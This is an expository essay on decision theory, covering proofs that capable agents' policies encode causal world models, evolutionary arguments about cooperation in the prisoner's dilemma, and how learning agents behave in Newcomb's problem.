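The proof finds the points at which the agent switches its choice. Suppose an agent bets on whether a lawn is wet and wins 1 if it is right. We tell it that, with probability q, someone has turned on the sprinkler, and that otherwise they have dried the lawn by hand. If a running sprinkler leaves the lawn wet 80 per cent of the time, the chance that the lawn is wet is 0.8q. The agent should switch from betting on "dry" to betting on "wet" when this passes one half, at q = 0.625. An observer who sees the switch can work back to the 80 per cent, since 0.5 / 0.625 = 0.8.

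The observer then repeats the test with the sprinkler turned off, using a soaked lawn as the alternative. If the lawn is wet only 10 per cent of the time without the sprinkler, the chance that it is wet is 0.1q + (1 − q), and the agent switches to "dry" at about q = 0.56. The observer can calculate the 10 per cent from that switching point. It differs from the 80 per cent found with the sprinkler on, so the observer can conclude from the agent's bets, without asking it about sprinklers, that the sprinkler affects the lawn.

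Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an approximate causal model is enough to find good decisions after such changes. Their assumptions are demanding, because the agent must cope with changes to every variable, including ones it never observes. The theorem also excludes most of the agents we are interested in, because their actions change their circumstances, as when the fruit agent moves to a new position. Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to such agents, but do not prove it.

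*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) covers agents that act on their surroundings. It assumes a finite environment whose rules don't change, in which the agent can see the current state and get from any state to any other. The agent's goals are sequences such as "get to the kitchen, then turn on the dishwasher", or a choice between several sequences. For every goal with up to n steps, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

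The policy of any such agent determines an estimate of how likely each action is to lead from one state to another. If P is the true probability, the error is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For example, if P is 0.5 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most about 0.075 when n is 101 and at most about 0.0075 when n is 10,001.

This proof also uses the point at which an agent switches from one option to another. Suppose a robot's push opens a stiff door 70 per cent of the time. We tell it to push the door ten times and give it a goal it can achieve in either of two ways: by succeeding at most r times or by succeeding more than r times. Its first action commits it to one of them. When r is 6, "more than 6" has a 65 per cent chance, so a perfect agent picks it. When r is 7, "at most 7" has a 62 per cent chance, so the agent switches to that. An observer who sees the robot switch at 7 can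 infer that a push works between about 65 and 74 per cent of the time. More pushes would narrow this range, while an imperfect agent would make its limits less certain.

In a deterministic environment every P is either 0 or 1, so the bound on the error is zero. This is because, if a push always opens the door, "succeed at most 6 times" is impossible, and even an agent that usually fails must pick the other alternative to have any chance.

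The agent needs a world model only if its goals have more than one step. Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent cares only about what happens immediately after its action, an observer can't infer useful limits on the probabilities even from an optimal policy. The fruit agent is an example. It needs to know that right is better than left, but an observer who saw only its choices could not work out how likely or how bad the fall would be.

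An agent that handles new goals may know less about causes than one that handles changed environments. It can plan just as well without knowing whether one feature of the current state causes another, but it needs to know this if someone might change one of those features directly.

### Containing a model without calculating

None of this shows that an agent makes "would" calculations. Suppose a table listed the best first action for each of the robot's either/or goals. An observer could query the table in the same way, find the same switch at 7, and recover the same probability, although the table never estimates anything. Richens and colleagues accept this, and claim only that the agent's policy encodes a model, not that the agent plans with it. *Math for AI safety* (2026) likewise says that the causal theorem leaves open whether the agent represents the model internally at all.

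An observer also cannot generally infer both an agent's goal and its model from its behaviour. An agent that steps right might want fruit and believe there is fruit on the right, or it might want to fall and believe there is a cliff there.

The theorems do imply that the information must get into the policy, even if a designer or an earlier process put it there. To conclude that the agent calculates with it, we need a further argument about storage. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, points out that the number of goals grows doubly exponentially with n. A table of responses to all of them would quickly become enormous, whereas a model of a few rooms and a planning procedure might be small. This extends the earlier argument about limited designers to goals as well as situations.

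Cifuentes extends the 2025 theorem to agents that act at random and cannot see the complete state of the world, and also shows how odd the test goals are. The goals have no time limit, so after its first action an agent can do as well as possible by wandering at random until it has made enough attempts. Only the first action requires intelligence, and it depends on one probability. The goals are therefore rather like exam questions about the world, which makes it less surprising that an agent needs to know the world to pass.

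What an agent needs to know also depends on whether its goals are about hidden states or about what it observes. Cifuentes describes a world in which every state looks the same. An agent with goals about the hidden states must still know the probabilities to choose well, even though it may never find out whether it succeeded. If its goals concern only what it observes, it can choose optimally without knowing anything about the hidden states. This seems closer to the situation of many animals, which need to find things that look, smell and taste like food.

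Real agents are also better at some goals than others. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove that an agent without memory that is less than optimal has a failure rate arbitrarily close to 100 per cent on some sufficiently long goals. They therefore test an agent's knowledge of one transition at a time. An agent that reliably achieves goals involving a particular door must have an accurate estimate for that door, but may be completely wrong about a corridor it never uses.

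Good average performance can be enough for an agent's policy to yield a fairly accurate model. Richens and colleagues trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but those that did well on average still had policies that yielded such a model. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) proves a version of the theorem for average performance.

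Nayebi also shows that, to perform well, an agent must know approximately what each action would lead to, but generally need not know what another action would have led to on a particular past occasion. A gambler may know that two slot machines each pay out half the time, without knowing whether the machine she didn't play would have paid. The exception is a deterministic environment, where the next state is a fixed function of the current state and the action. An agent that knows this function also knows what the untaken action would have produced.

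All these results assume that the world responds to what the agent does, not to its program or reasons. Nayebi makes this explicit by assuming that choosing an action is approximately equivalent to an intervention. The theorems therefore help explain why competent agents have causal knowledge in ordinary surroundings, but they don't support using causal "would"s against a predictor.

### When like meets like

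Drescher argues in *Transcript* that if creatures evolved in his virtual world, we could expect them to choose by evaluating their actions, because they would benefit from doing so. He also argues that causal evaluation does badly in a prisoner's dilemma with the following payoffs in dollars:

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 99 | 0 |
| Defect | 100 | 1 |

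CDT recommends defecting, which always earns $1 more, so two players who use CDT get $1 each instead of $99.

The philosopher Brian Skyrms showed in *Darwin Meets the Logic of Decision* (1994) that natural selection need not favor the behavior CDT recommends. Suppose some animals always cooperate, others always defect, and the payoffs are offspring instead of dollars. If the animals meet at random, defectors do better. But if they tend to meet their own type, we have to calculate each type's average payoff from the partners that type actually meets, as EDT recommends.

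Let x be the proportion of cooperators. In a share r of meetings an animal meets its own type, and in the rest it meets a random member of the population. A cooperator then meets another cooperator with probability r + (1 − r)x, and a defector meets a cooperator with probability (1 − r)x. Their average payoffs are:

- Cooperator: 99 × (r + (1 − r)x) = 99r + 99(1 − r)x
- Defector: 1 + 99 × (1 − r)x

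The terms containing x are the same, so cooperators do better when 99r > 1, however common they are. It is enough for slightly more than 1 per cent of meetings to be with an animal's own type. If half the population cooperates, the averages are:

| Share of meetings with own type (r) | Cooperators | Defectors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49.50 | 50.50 |
| 0.02 | 50.49 | 49.51 |
| 0.5 | 74.25 | 25.75 |
| 1 | 99 | 1 |

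Cooperation can also spread even when cooperators start out rare. If r is 0.1 and cooperators make up 1 per cent of the population, they average about 10.8 offspring and defectors 1.9. The share of cooperators rises to 5.5 per cent in the next generation and about 13 per cent in the one after that.

Animals often meet their own type because relatives live near each other. A cooperator in this game gives up 1 and the other player gains 99, so the condition 99r > 1 has the same form as the biologist W. D. Hamilton's rule that selection favours helping relatives when relatedness times benefit exceeds cost.

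Skyrms's result is a serious objection to the idea that evolution always rewards causal reasoning. But it concerns which behaviour spreads, not how animals estimate the outcomes of their options. The animals in his model don't have to reason at all, and a cooperator could be a bacterium.

Selection could also produce cooperation without changing how an animal interprets "would". Suppose an animal evaluates its actions causally but values each of the other animal's offspring at w times one of its own. Cooperating then changes the value of the outcome by 99w − 1, whatever the other animal does, so the animal cooperates if w is more than 1/99. A causal reasoner that cares enough about its sister therefore behaves as selection requires, because its concern for her leads it to cooperate where an EDT reasoner would rely on probabilities.

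### Evolution and learning in Newcomb's problem

Max Albert and Ronald Heiner applied a similar idea in *An Indirect-Evolution Approach to Newcomb's Problem*. In models of indirect evolution, agents choose according to their preferences, but their actual payoffs determine which preferences spread. An agent that dislikes greed so much that taking the second box feels worse than losing $1,000 will take one box even if it reasons causally. If the predictor can reliably detect this preference, agents who have it will usually find the million, while others usually won't.

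If having more money leads to having more offspring, the dislike of greed spreads. A designer who uses CDT would build in the same dislike for the same reason, if she could do so before the prediction. Selection therefore favours one-boxers where such predictors are common, but this doesn't show whether they have unusual "would"s or unusual tastes.

An agent can also learn to one-box within its own lifetime. In *Doing What Has Worked Well in the Past Leads to Evidential Decision Theory*, Caspar Oesterheld considers agents that favour whichever action has been followed by the highest rewards. Suppose such an agent plays Newcomb's problem many times, sometimes taking one box and sometimes both. If the predictor usually predicts each choice correctly, the agent's average reward for each action will come close to EDT's estimate, so the agent learns to take one box. It does not need to know that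 there is a predictor, and it never considers whether its choice causes anything.

The result depends on what the predictor can foresee. In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (2021), James Bell, Linda Linsefors, Caspar Oesterheld and Joar Skalse studied agents that choose partly at random. In their model, the environment can respond to the agent's policy, including how likely the agent is to take each action, but not to the random draw that determines a particular choice.

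Suppose an agent takes one box with probability q, and the predictor fills the opaque box with the same probability. In any given round, the forecast is then independent of what the agent does. The agent's records show:

- One box: q × $1,000,000
- Both boxes: q × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Taking both boxes always looks $1,000 better, so the agent does it more often, q falls, and the opaque box is full less often. The agent ends up getting about $1,000 a round, while an agent that always took only the opaque box would get $1,000,000. An agent learning about the two bills made the same mistake when its predictor could not foresee when the agent would explore.

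Bell and colleagues prove that a learner that estimates the value of each action can settle only on a "ratifiable" policy, meaning one where every action it takes is the best available given that the environment already expects that policy. In this version of Newcomb's problem, the only ratifiable policy is to take both boxes. In some other environments a ratifiable policy exists, but this kind of learner normally can't settle on it.

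Suppose the predictor foresees the actual choice in a share s of rounds and only knows q in the rest. One-boxing then earns s × $1,000,000 − $1,000 more on average than two-boxing, so the learner comes to prefer one box when s is above 0.1 per cent. This calculation has the same form as 99r > 1 in the prisoner's dilemma. Both multiply how often something else varies with the agent's choice by how much the agent gains when it does.

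### Are predictors and copies rare enough?

Causal "would"s may be common because agents seldom face accurate predictors or copies of themselves. Without them, CDT and EDT usually recommend the same action, so an agent rarely does worse by considering only what its actions cause. The two theories also disagree about bets on the distant past, but those are presumably even rarer.

CDT and EDT can disagree even without a predictor. Someone who takes a remedy only when she is ill will record worse days with it than without it. If she compared only the averages, she would stop taking a remedy that works. She can avoid this mistake by comparing ill days with the remedy to ill days without it. EDT tells her to use everything she knows, including how she feels, so it gives the same advice as CDT once she accounts for what prompted her choice. The two theories therefore agree only if an agent's choices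 have few hidden influences or the agent knows itself fairly well.

Agreement between causal and evidential "would"s also can't explain why the causal ones are more common, since it favours neither. Richens and Everitt's theorem suggests a reason. If the army closes its bases or starts dropping cargo by parachute, the old correlation between airstrips and cargo becomes useless, but an islander who knows why cargo arrived can work out what to expect now. Causal knowledge remains useful when the surroundings change, so it has an advantage over a record of correlations even if both give the same answers in the original surroundings.

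It is harder to judge whether predictors and copies are rare. Many animals live among relatives, so correlated behaviour is not unusual. Caring about relatives can make up for the limits of causal reasoning in these cases, but only if the animal can recognize its relatives or usually meets them. People also constantly predict one another, but CDT and EDT agree in many of these cases because the choice affects how others act later. For example, a person who cheats today causes others to avoid her tomorrow. The theories disagree mainly when someone acts on a prediction of a choice and the choice itself has no further effects.

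The size of the gain matters as well as how often predictors appear. Suppose one decision in 10,000 involves a predictor, and a non-causal "would" then earns an animal 500 extra units of food. The average gain is 0.05 units per decision. If detecting predictors uses more energy per decision than that food provides, selection favours animals that ignore them. Nobody seems to have measured the gain or the energy used, so the explanation is plausible but untested.

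It also does not apply equally to every agent. Two people rarely reason so similarly that one can treat the other's choice as a copy of her own, but a program can run on thousands of computers at once, and anyone who has its code can predict it by running it. A designer who gave such a program causal "would"s because they worked well for animals would be assuming that copies and accurate predictors are rare, which is no longer true for her program.
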